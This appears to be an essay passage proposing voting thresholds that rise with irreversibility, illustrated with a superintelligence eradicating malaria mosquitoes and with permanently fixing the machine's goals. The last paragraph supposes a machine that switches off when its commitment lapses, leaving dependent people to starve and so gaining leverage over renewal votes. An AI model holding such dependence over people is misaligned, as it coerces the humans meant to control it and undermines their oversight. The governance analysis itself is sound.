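Moldovanu and Rosar's formula suggests a schedule for cases where people can wait. The weights in the table are illustrative guesses about how much an action's later effects matter compared with those in the present period.

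| How lasting the action is | Example | Weight of later effects | Votes needed to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later vote can cheaply undo it | Changing train timetables | Any | More than 50% |
| It lasts about a generation | Flooding a valley | 3 | 67% |
| It lasts for centuries | Redirecting a major river | 99 | 91% |
| Nobody can ever undo it | Fixing the machine's goals | 9,999 | 99% |

Even under the rule in the last row, humanity can overrule up to 80 million people. That rule is close to unanimity, but a single holdout can't use it to extort everyone else.

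Suppose a superintelligence could wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria by releasing a genetic change that spreads through every wild population. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, and 85 per cent of voters support the plan. Extinction is permanent, so the plan needs 99 per cent support and fails. The superintelligence could instead release sterile males every year, which suppresses the mosquitoes only for as long as the releases continue. This second plan needs a simple majority and passes.

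If the releases prevent nine tenths of the deaths, the schedule works fairly well. About 60,000 people die each year while voters wait for more evidence about the effects of extinction. That is terrible, but waiting may be justified if losing the mosquitoes could cause a famine. If the releases don't work, the schedule allows slightly more than 1 per cent of voters to keep a baseline under which 12 million people die in 20 years. Refusing is then at least partly permanent, and the threshold should fall towards one half. The schedule doesn't specify how far, because that depends on how people weigh those deaths against an uncertain harm to nature.

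Suppose 92 per cent of people want to fix the superintelligence's goals permanently. The proposal would fail because an irreversible action needs 99 per cent support, and this seems right. Opinions may shift, future generations have no vote, and little is lost by waiting if the machine already behaves well. Fixing the goals for only 20 years would need 67 per cent, so the same majority could easily pass that instead.

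If people depend on the machine after 20 years, and it switches off when the commitment lapses, they starve. Refusing to renew is then as permanent as renewing, so a bare majority could extend the commitment again and again. Requiring a larger majority for each renewal would only make starvation more likely. To keep the commitment temporary, people would need enough farms, hospitals and power stations that work without the machine to survive a vote against renewal.
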